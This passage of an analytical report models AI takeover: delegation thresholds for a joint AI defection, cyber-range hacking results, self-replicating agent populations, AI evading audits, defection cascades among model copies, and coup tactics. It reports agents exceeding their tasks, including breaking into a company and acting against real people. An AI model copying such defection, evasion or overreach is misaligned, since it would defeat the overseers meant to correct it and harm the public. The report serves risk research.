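The figures for drones and loyal systems concern people who use AI to take power, rather than AI systems that jointly defect from their controllers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson mostly assumes that AI does what its controllers want, which he considers the most likely outcome.

Davidson says that once AI controls large parts of an army, or has built an armed force in its own factories, it could seize power for itself in much the same way as it could for a human leader. Other steps toward taking power would be harder without a human leader. People can legally set up companies, buy weapons and push an army to automate faster than is wise. They can also win an election and then dismantle the checks on their power, whereas no country would accept an AI as president.

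On the other hand, he thinks AI systems from different companies are more likely to work together if they are acting for themselves than for a human. If one company's boss secretly makes its AI loyal to him, there is no particular reason for a rival's AI to share that loyalty, so it could help to stop him. But if one company accidentally fails to align its AI, its rivals have probably made the same mistake. The joint share would therefore probably be higher in a defection than in a human coup.

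The assumption that everyone else stands aside is the part that transfers worst from human coups to an AI defection. Soldiers who stay in their barracks during a coup expect to have jobs and lives under the next president. They would have much less reason to accept a government of machines if they knew they were getting one, so AI systems might hide behind a human general. Machines programmed to do nothing in a crisis would be just as passive whoever was behind it, so the 10% figure applies best to an army that is already almost entirely automated.

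In Davidson's examples, the threshold depends heavily on how much of an army's strength the defectors need. If half of the army's AI systems defect together and need 10% of its total strength, the threshold is 20% automation (10% divided by 50%). If the rest of the army resists and the defectors need more than a third of the army's total strength, the threshold is above 67%. These figures are for one country, and a decisive defection would also have to deal with people outside it who could come to its aid.

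### What the counts leave out

The number of workers is a poor guide to how quickly they could make anything. Weapons need factories, raw materials and testing, and extra thinking speeds up only part of that. Researchers have to wait for experiments to finish however many colleagues they have. A company might also struggle to find useful work for 300 million new employees within a year, since somebody would have to divide up the work and check the results. AI managers could do some of this, and copies of one model might cooperate better than strangers do. But nobody has run an organisation of that size, so multiplying the output of one copy by 300 million probably overstates what the copies could do together.

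The hardware would also be conspicuous. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100 million of them would draw as much as 70 gigawatts before cooling, although newer chips do the same work with less power. People could attack that electricity supply, at least until the AI systems controlled their own power stations.

Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that people would stop a takeover in time, because civil wars show how fast a population can go from peace to fighting once it sees an opportunity. But the people opposing the AI systems could also mobilize quickly. A failed early takeover attempt might persuade governments to cooperate when years of argument had not. His comparison of numbers leaves out this human response and any AI systems that side with humans.

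Even a side that could win might prefer not to fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard theory from international relations, in which war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so that both could do better by striking a deal. Suppose that AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 100, that AI would win a war 60% of the time, and that a war would cost each side 15. AI can expect 45 from fighting and humanity 25. Any deal that gives AI between 45 and 75 is better for both than war. (These numbers are invented.)

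Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between AI and humanity would be relatively likely, for three reasons. First, AI's abilities are hard to measure, so each side might overrate its chances of winning. If AI in the example thought it had a 90% chance, it would demand at least 75. If humanity thought it had a 60% chance, it would demand at least 45, and no deal could satisfy both. Second, a deal might not hold once AI becomes much stronger. Third, the two sides might lack shared limits, such as sparing each other's cities, because AI systems may not have cities. His analysis is for AI with roughly human-level power, and he says it does not apply to AI so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting people.

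His argument gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would attack once there were enough of them to win. It is less reassuring about irreversible loss, since a deal that gave AI 75% of the world's resources could also leave people unable to recover.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The published figures run from 10 soldiers to 50 billion workers, but they could all describe a single event. Suppose a country's leading AI company runs 300 million copies of one model, which also controls the army's 100,000 armed drones. The copies turn on their operators, and 3 million of them (1%) plan the operation while the rest carry on as normal. They take over 10,000 drones (10%) and use them to occupy the capital. The other drones do nothing because the copies have blocked their orders. To hold the country afterwards, the copies need a million more drones and tens of millions of people to keep the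 power stations and chip factories running.

Depending on what is counted, the number of AI systems it took to defeat this country was 300 million (the copies that existed), 3 million (the copies that planned the attack), 10,000 (the drones that carried it out) or over a million (the drones that kept control). The country could have got into this position with AI doing 5% of its work, if the copies were all researchers at one company, or 80%, if they were running most of the country's offices.

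## How more capable AI would need less delegation

Karnofsky and Davidson mostly had in mind AI about as skilled as a person. A more capable AI could do more with each machine it controlled and could also gain control of machines nobody had given it, so it should need less delegation to defeat people.

The threshold can be drawn as a curve on a graph, with the AI's capability on the horizontal axis and its embedding (how widely people have given AI access to real functions, equipment and authority) on the vertical axis. Only a society below the curve could reverse a joint defection.

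Measuring capability on a single scale is a simplification, because an AI might be a brilliant hacker and a poor strategist. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. This AI can also make and carry out plans, and understands how gaining power over people would affect them. These abilities could improve at different speeds.

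### The two ends of the curve

At one extreme, AI does any job about as well as a competent person, and it dispatches the electricity, drives the lorries, runs most of the factories and flies most of the police drones. If these systems defected together, they would need no special cunning, because people would already have given them the equipment. At the other extreme, AI is far better than any person at hacking, engineering and persuasion, but people use it only as a research assistant in one company. To win, it would have to get out of the company's computers and acquire nearly everything else it needed.

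The simple formula for the threshold is *r* (the hostile share that people could overcome) divided by *j* (the joint share). It leaves out anything the defectors seize. If they could take a share *s* of capacity in the opening days, on top of what people had delegated to them, the threshold would be (*r* − *s*) divided by *j*. This table uses invented figures, and half of the delegated systems defect in every row.

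| AI | Hostile share people can overcome (*r*) | Share the AI can seize (*s*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level | 40% | 5% | 70% |
| More capable | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Far more capable | 20% | 19% | 2% |

The threshold falls both because *r* drops and because more capable AI could seize more. The threshold in the last row is very sensitive to *s*. It would be 22% if the most capable AI could seize only 9%, and zero if it could seize 20%. Karnofsky worried about the zero-threshold case when he wrote of a single system with little competition for hardware.

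Published stories of AI takeover differ in how much they rely on AI capability or delegation. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a writer who works at OpenAI and Harvard, compares two of them. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable escapes but still needs delegation, so it releases a virus to make people desperate enough for a cure to give it computing power and physical resources. In *AI 2027*, a series of increasingly capable and untrustworthy systems works inside AI companies and national security agencies. The essay's writer considers the second story much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability.

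### Taking over machines that other software runs

An AI that hacks into a factory's control system has much the same power over the factory as an AI that the owner put in charge. This works only on machines that software already controls, though the software need not be AI. An AI can't hack a valve that only turns by hand, so the curve would be higher in a country that had kept more of its equipment offline.

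The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

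AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that every run these two OpenAI models completed was a success, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to solve the range. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models received a goal but no method, and worked out new techniques themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

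The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security lists AISI's own caveats, including that no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and a misconfigured router let the models skip an intended stage. The models' target was an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), which is well short of controlling a power station. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

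Tests on real software and hardware give a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, found that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% at each of these levels, and neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, while it was still testing the model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level.

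These results show that *s* is probably above zero for a current model without safeguards, but not how large it is. A joint defection would need many break-ins at about the same time, and the AI would have to keep what it took while the owners tried to disconnect it. Agents have already gone beyond their tasks. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which agents acted against real people.

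### Persuading and paying people

An AI without robots could use people instead, including by persuading them. The strongest recent evidence on persuasion is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford by Hackenburg and colleagues. They found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

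Persuading an engineer to let a stranger into a substation is probably harder than persuading someone to give to charity, because the engineer risks prison and has time to reconsider. Failed attempts could also expose the AI. If it approached 10,000 engineers and persuaded 1% of them, it would gain 100 helpers, but the other 9,900 could report it. A more capable AI might face less of this risk because it would choose its targets more carefully.

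Paying people avoids some of these problems, because an employer does not have to explain what a job is for. An AI with money could rent a warehouse or hire a courier without persuading anyone to betray anything. It would have more trouble hiring people for work that looked like an attack, and it could not pay them if the banks stopped working. Paying people is therefore more useful for quiet preparation than for holding power after an open defection.

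### Designing new equipment

A very capable AI might invent weapons or robots that make existing armies less useful. The evidence for this is indirect. AI has improved quickly at research in software and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, but more slowly where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

Design is also only part of the work. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* points out that someone planning a biological, chemical or nuclear attack must obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing. Such attacks are very rare, while cyberattacks are common. An AI that designed a new kind of robot would face the same physical obstacles, and it would need factories that people had delegated to it, or that it had seized or rented. New designs could make those factories far more dangerous, but would do little for an AI without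 factories.

### How fast capability is rising

The best-known measure of general capability is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people took, that it completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

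The measurements have become less certain as the models have improved. In January 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model's successor reached about 12 hours within months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and says that measurements above that level are unreliable with its existing tasks.

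This is mainly because the tasks were too short. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model that completes nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Cotra adds that, for the longest tasks, METR has more often estimated people's completion times than measured them.

In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its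 staff found none of them useful.

Independent reanalyses support the trend more than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

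Success on benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, far below METR's figures for its test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like these that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. The OpenAI numbers support the claim that the forecasts exaggerate, but they are weaker evidence that progress is slow, since success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

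AI progress may be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

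If AI capability rises in months while armies and power grids take years to automate, a society could cross the curve without delegating more. In the table above, a country that has delegated 10% of its capacity is safe from the first two kinds of AI but not from the third. Christiano once guessed that people would probably be all right if every AI that existed then turned on them. *Quickly, There's No Time* reported after his November talks that he now thinks a takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

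### Takeover-capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls an AI *takeover-capable* if, roughly, it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it tried in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. The AI could take over in stages, for example by escaping and building a more powerful AI under its control. Helping its developers or a foreign government to seize power would also count as taking over.

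A commenter objected that the condition about everyone else had too much influence on whether an AI counted as takeover-capable. If a leading AI company somehow knew that no rival would ever have powerful AI, it could take its time and would have an enormous advantage over the rest of the world. It might well have a 25% chance of taking over, in which case its existing AI would count as takeover-capable. The commenter suggested counting only cases where the original AI ended up holding the power, which would clearly exclude the systems of the time.

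The commenter also proposed asking when it would be catastrophic for an adversary to steal a model, and when it would be catastrophic for an uncontrolled AI to seek power. To answer the second question, one could compare a world where developers start judging the danger well today with one where they start six months later. If the delay at least doubled the risk of an AI-assisted takeover, the AI would already be dangerous enough for its power-seeking to count as catastrophic.

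Greenblatt agreed that his definition had problems, but he found these alternatives harder to reason about. In his revised version, AI is takeover-capable once no plausible intervention in known human institutions within a few months would prevent a plausible takeover. An AI secretly running on OpenAI's computers would not qualify if outsiders could still defeat it by imposing better security on the company. The commenter asked what could stop China, which might hide its data centres and factories underground. Greenblatt replied that he meant to count a delay as success.

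Under the revision, an AI is takeover-capable roughly if its defection would be decisive within a few months. Whether an AI qualifies generally depends on its surroundings. The same model might qualify in a country with an automated army but not in one where people still hold the weapons. On the graph, takeover-capable AI is any AI in a society above the curve, and only an AI that needs no granted access would qualify everywhere.

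### Defenders would have better AI too

The falling curve is based on the assumption that people's defences stay much the same as AI becomes more capable. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Programmers neglect security partly because fixing old code takes time away from new features, and AI speeds up both. Small hospitals and town halls that cannot afford security staff could use AI to monitor their networks around the clock. Eventually AI might help to prove mathematically that widely used programs lack certain flaws. The essay acknowledges that attackers may gain more in the short run because they may adopt AI sooner.

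Zero Energy does not settle the question, because nobody was defending the network. If good defences raised *r* from 20% to 35% and cut *s* from 19% to 5% in the last row of the table, the threshold would be 60% instead of 2%, only a little lower than for human-level AI. If defences improved faster than attacks, the threshold could even rise as AI became more capable.

This depends on the defending AI staying loyal. The essay argues that it could, based on what it calls "bounded misalignment", meaning that current models cut corners and break instructions, but generally do so while attempting the task they were given, and do not secretly pursue some other goal. If that continues, one model can monitor another without the two colluding. The essay doesn't rule out that more capable models will scheme. If they did, and the defending models joined the defection, people would lose this protection.

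Using AI for cyberdefense also increases delegation. For example, an AI that installs security fixes at a hospital overnight needs administrator access to the hospital's computers. The essay suggests that defenders could secure many different systems partly by securing one common layer of AI, which would be cheaper and more reliable against outside hackers. But a flaw in that layer would give the defectors access to all those systems at once.

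## Mathematical models with a critical population or share

After defecting, a group of AI systems might grow by starting copies of itself on stolen computers or by winning over other systems. Some mathematical models of this kind of growth have a tipping point, a size below which the group dies out and above which it keeps growing.

### Agents that add more agents

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use a model from biology to ask whether misaligned AI agents could have a strong Allee effect. This is the ecologists' term for a critical population below which a species declines, which can occur where cooperation matters enough. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen had found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

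These models measure the population in *units*, which are active AI systems that can help add further units. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) onto a new server does not add a unit until the copy is running and taking part. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system. Units can add others by using stolen credentials to run more agents, hacking a computer and installing a freely available model, smuggling out their own weights, or recruiting an AI system already running. The population shrinks when units run out of computing budget, or when people detect them or shut them down.

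In the model, the population gains κ new units for each existing one after a successful attempt, and loses a fraction μ of its units in the time an attempt takes. With the invented values κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a population of 100 gains 50 units when everyone succeeds and loses 10 in each such interval whether or not anyone succeeds.

If each unit works alone and succeeds with probability q, a population of N units changes by N(κq − μ) per interval. It grows only if q is greater than μ/κ, which is 20% here. With a success rate of 5%, 100 units gain 2.5 and lose 10 per interval, while 1,000 units gain 25 and lose 100, so both populations shrink by 7.5%. Without collaboration, a larger population therefore can't make up for a success rate below the threshold.

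Collaboration changes this because the chance of success depends on how many units work on the attempt. Crawley and Tanaka replace q with p(N), the probability that a joint attempt by N units succeeds. The population then grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ, and a larger group can pass that level without any of its members improving.

### Deriving the critical size

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking as a search through branching choices. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, but resolves only a constant fraction of the cases that still fail. Extra work therefore helps less and less. Their formula compares a population of N with a population that somebody has already tested, which has size N_ref and success rate p_ref:

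p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−αβ)

The symbol α describes how useful work grows with the number of units. It is 1 if twice as many units do twice as much useful work, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The symbol β describes how quickly extra work reduces failures. Only their product αβ affects the result, so nobody has to measure the two separately.

The critical size N_crit is the size at which gains equal losses, so that p(N_crit) = μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka call this required success rate p_crit. Putting it into the formula gives

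(1 − p_ref) × (N_crit / N_ref)^(−αβ) = 1 − p_crit

and solving for N_crit gives

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/αβ)

For example, with a reference success rate of 5%, a required rate of 20% and a combined exponent αβ of 0.1, the fraction in brackets is 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875. Raising it to the tenth power gives about 5.6, so the critical size is about 5.6 times the tested population. If the agents became more capable and the reference rate rose to 10%, the critical size would fall to about 3.2 times the tested population. The table applies the first case to a tested population of 16, using the invented gains and losses from above.

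| Units | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average gain per 100 units | Loss per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.0% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 32 | 11.4% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 64 | 17.3% | 8.6 | 10 |
| 89 | 20.0% | 10.0 | 10 |
| 128 | 22.8% | 11.4 | 10 |

A laboratory that correctly found that 16 agents could not sustain themselves would be wrong to conclude the same about 128. Crawley and Tanaka's own example also starts with 16 agents. With a reference rate of 10%, a required rate of 20% and a much smaller exponent of 0.035, the critical size is about 463 agents. If the agents duplicate some of their work (α = 0.72), the critical size rises to about 1,700.

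The equation describes the average outcome, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. At 89 units it fails four times out of five, and the group loses 10% of its members each time. A success adds a net 40%, so four failures and one success leave the group at about 92% of its original size. If joint attempts really worked this way, the typical group would have to be bigger than the formula suggests to avoid shrinking.

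### How much depends on one exponent

There is little evidence about the exponent β. OpenAI published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test in which agents write working exploits for known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results at five settings of the model and got β between 0.025 and 0.069. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, they got 0.11 to 0.33. They warn against extrapolating from these fits, since many other curves would pass through three points, and neither test measures whether agents can add more agents.

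The critical size depends heavily on which exponent in this range is used. With the illustrative rates of 5% and 20%, an exponent of 0.069 puts it at about 12 times the tested population, and an exponent of 0.025 puts it at about 970 times. For 16 tested agents, the critical size is between roughly 190 and more than 15,000 agents. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, which falls between these estimates, so we can't use the model to determine whether a deployment of that size would exceed the critical size for hacking.

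The tipping point could also disappear if all the agents report to one coordinator with limited capacity, because adding more agents eventually achieves nothing. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, with a moderately tight bottleneck, the population can grow only if the exponent is above about 0.026. If crowding makes the agents interfere with one another, the population grows only between a lower and an upper limit, about 760 and 2,600 in the example.

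A more doubtful assumption is that each success adds units in proportion to the number that already exist. This makes sense if one stolen password gives access to a cloud provider with plenty of spare machines, since every unit can then set up more. It makes less sense if each break-in yields only one company's servers. If a success always added 50 units, a group of 1,000 that lost 100 per interval would shrink even if it succeeded in every interval.

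Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for asking questions rather than a source of predictions. It most needs measurements of how often agents succeed at adding further agents, taken in a sealed environment at several population sizes. Testers would also have to measure κ, which depends on how much computing power a break-in yields, and μ, which depends on how fast defenders find and remove the intruders. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually while taking these measurements, and to repeat the measurements for every new generation of AI models.

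### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the agents in their population are misaligned. A 2026 model by the research group EleutherAI instead describes how common uncooperative AI would become. It covers only the labour of building new AI, and divides the part done by AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is behaviour that thorough later audits would flag and that tends to pass itself on to successor systems. Cooperative labour also tends to pass itself on, but the audits would not flag it. Labour is counted by task, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks has 5% of its labour in the uncooperative pool.

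Each pool helps train the next generation, which inherits its habits. In the central version of the model, neither pool has an advantage in doing this. But some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative successors, through oversights or badly chosen training goals. EleutherAI calls this *leakage* and sets it at about 6% of the work that people and cooperative AI do. The model assumes no leakage in the other direction, since mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative.

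Detection and repair limit the uncooperative pool. The model assumes that developers currently detect half of the uncooperative behaviour and have fixed a little over half of what they detect, so about 28% gets stopped. Fixes apply to new leakage as well as to existing misbehaviour. However, uncooperative labour works on evading detection, and growing automation makes AI harder to monitor even when no AI is trying to evade it.

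The model starts with 5% of AI labour uncooperative and people doing five times as much development work as AI. At that point, 5% of new AI labour is also uncooperative, so the share holds steady. If AI did all the work and nothing else changed, people would no longer dilute the habits that uncooperative AI passes on, so 8% of new labour would be uncooperative and the share would climb. It would level off at about 16% if developers kept stopping 28% of the misbehaviour. But as the share grows, there is more evasion and less cooperative labour to do the monitoring, so developers end up stopping only about 19%, and the share levels off at about 25%.

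EleutherAI treats any share of uncooperative labour above 10% as high risk. It says it chose this line "somewhat arbitrarily", and the model's equations have no threshold there. In the central case, the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI does as much of the development work as people. Under slightly more pessimistic assumptions, uncooperative labour takes over the whole pool.

Any one of these more optimistic assumptions would keep the share below 10%: half the leakage, about three times as much monitoring, or repairs that are six times as fast. When the uncertain numbers were drawn at random from ranges judged plausible, 35% of the resulting futures stayed below that threshold. Tracking the misbehaviour that developers detect would not reliably show which future was under way, because every good path in the sample looked nearly the same as some bad path.

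The evidence for the central figure is weak. The paper takes an observed rate of about 2.5%, based on OpenAI's monitoring of deception and Google DeepMind's simulated sabotage tests. It doubles this to get the initial 5%, on the guess that developers see half of what happens. The paper's inputs would allow anything from about 1% to 67%. The paper also treats all current misbehaviour as if it passed itself on, while acknowledging that this is not true today and predicting that it will become more true. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative pool would end up at about 1.5%.

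The 25% figure measures the share of tasks that are uncooperative, which is different from the joint share. A quarter of tasks could be uncooperative because every system misbehaves occasionally and independently of the others. Conversely, a flaw that shows up in very few tasks could still make every copy of a model defect at the same time.

The authors also trust the model least when the uncooperative pool is large, which is the case its main result concerns. They leave out effects they expect to matter then, such as uncooperative AI attacking the cooperative AI, or developers moving staff and computing power from new models to safety. The model assumes that people see the misbehaviour increase and do not change their policy.

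Developers could reduce much of the remaining uncertainty by keeping old models and the settings in which they worked, and re-examining them with each new generation of audits. Newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in the same Anthropic models, as the mathematical model predicts. Once newer audits stopped finding more in an old model, developers would have a good estimate of its true rate of misbehaviour and of how much they had originally missed. In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, one of the mathematical model's builders is fairly optimistic that such a model could become accurate enough to be useful. How effectively misbehaviour leads to more misbehaviour is harder to measure, because it depends on the best strategy that uncooperative AI discovers, and simulations may not include that strategy.

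### One missing participant

Neither model covers why a system that has behaved well so far would join a defection, but an older model from sociology does. Christiano compared a joint defection to a revolt, in which each participant waits to see whether others will move. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out how sensitive the outcome is to small differences between the participants. Each person in his model has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person does. This report calls it the *joining point* to avoid confusion with the delegation threshold.

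Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One has a joining point of 0 and will riot alone, one has a joining point of 1 and will riot once one other person does, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a joining point of 2 replaces the person with a joining point of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The riot ends with one participant, although the two crowds are almost identical.

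The jump also occurs without this tidy arrangement. Granovetter tried a crowd whose joining points follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot until the standard deviation passes about 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does. This is another reason, besides the one Christiano gave, to treat good behaviour by AI systems as weak evidence of what they want.

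In the original model, people follow their joining points exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets them make occasional mistakes, so that a few act too early or too late. Without mistakes, a quarter of the groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With mistakes, all of them reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually filled the gap by accident. Groups of 1,000 have more such accidents and took only about 10 rounds.

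This matters for AI because thousands of copies of one model may have nearly the same joining point. Suppose that each of 10,000 copies would defect after seeing 10 others do so. None would go first, so none defects. But if each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting by mistake, about 10 will, and the rest will follow. With 1,000 copies, only about one would defect by mistake, and the others probably wouldn't follow. If each copy instead waited for 1% of the others to defect, the larger deployment would be no more dangerous, because about 100 copies would have to defect by mistake before the rest joined. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether AI systems would respond to each other's defections at all, or whether they would respond to the number or the share of defectors.

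Whether a cascade spreads also depends on who can see whom. Granovetter's co-worker simulated a crowd that riots in full when everyone counts equally, and found that it usually produced only one rioter when friends counted for more than strangers. People can decide which AI systems share a message channel, so they have some control over this.

More delegation would probably lower the joining points, since Christiano expects an easier takeover to need fewer early defectors. The riot model cannot show by how much. It also leaves out the result of the fight, so everyone in the square could riot and still lose to the police. To calibrate the model, researchers could tell an AI system that various numbers of other systems had defected and record the number at which it joined them. The results would be hard to trust if the system suspected a test.

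### Adding a human response

None of these models accounts for weapons, buildings or power supplies. A population of agents could pass its critical size and spread across thousands of hijacked servers without being able to take over a power station. It would be hard to eradicate, but its defection would not necessarily be decisive.

Force and human response could enter Crawley and Tanaka's equation through the loss rate μ. In the example where 16 units succeed 5% of the time and the critical size is 89, suppose people responded to the attack by removing 20% of the units per interval instead of 10%. The required success rate would double to 40%, and the critical size would rise to about 1,600. If people could remove half the units per interval, no population would grow, however large. If armed machines kept people away from the servers and losses fell to 2%, the required rate would be 4%,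 and even the original 16 units would grow. Losses would also fall if people depended on the units and hesitated to remove them.

How quickly people respond also matters. Suppose 128 units get loose and people need time to raise the removal rate from 10% to 20%. On average, the population would take about 55 intervals to reach 1,600, after which the higher rate would no longer shrink it. Crawley and Tanaka do not estimate how long an interval lasts. If an attempt to add units takes an hour, people have a little over two days to respond, and if it takes a week, about a year.

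## How much of an army or police force has had to defect to topple a government

Coups are the closest historical parallel to a joint AI defection, because part of an armed force turns on the government it serves and the outcome depends largely on what the rest of the force does. Political scientists have listed about 500 coup attempts since 1950, roughly half of them successful. Most of these lists record only whether each attempt succeeded, and a few add who led it, so they are only an indirect guide to how much of an army has to defect.

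### Why a minority can win

Davidson took his view of coups from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of why some succeed and others fail. Singh collected every known attempt between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had been on both sides of several coups. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

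A colonel who dislikes the plotters of a coup may still join them if he expects them to win. Suppose, with invented values, that being on the government's side when it wins is worth 3 to him, being on the plotters' side when they win is worth 2, since he keeps his job and his soldiers stay alive, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability *p*, joining them is worth 2*p* and opposing them is worth 3(1 − *p*), so he joins when *p* is above 60%. A colonel who likes the plotters has the values 3 and 2 swapped, so he joins when *p* is above 40%. If the plotters can raise everyone's estimate from 30% to 70%, both colonels will join them without changing their politics.

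Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose, according to a review of his book by Orbach, a historian of coups (*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, 2017). They looked for the likely winner, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge (*#Reviewing Seizing Power*), thinks this helps to explain why coups usually kill few people, since officers do not want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause or start a firefight with their own army.

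Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled. They seize the main radio station and announce that the armed forces support them, whether or not this is true. In the AXRP interview, Davidson described another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Each commander sees that nobody objects and takes the silence for support.

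The same process can defeat a much stronger force. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials and generals tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Singh, they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

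### Luttwak's handbook

Edward Luttwak's earlier handbook, *Coup d'État* (1968), puts more weight on secrecy, speed and tactical skill. According to Time's *How to Seize a Country*, Luttwak estimated that the average coup lasted about 13 hours from launch. Plotters cannot defeat an army in that time, so they have to stop most of it from reaching the capital. They might bribe a single technician to silence an airport control tower, or park trucks across the runways.

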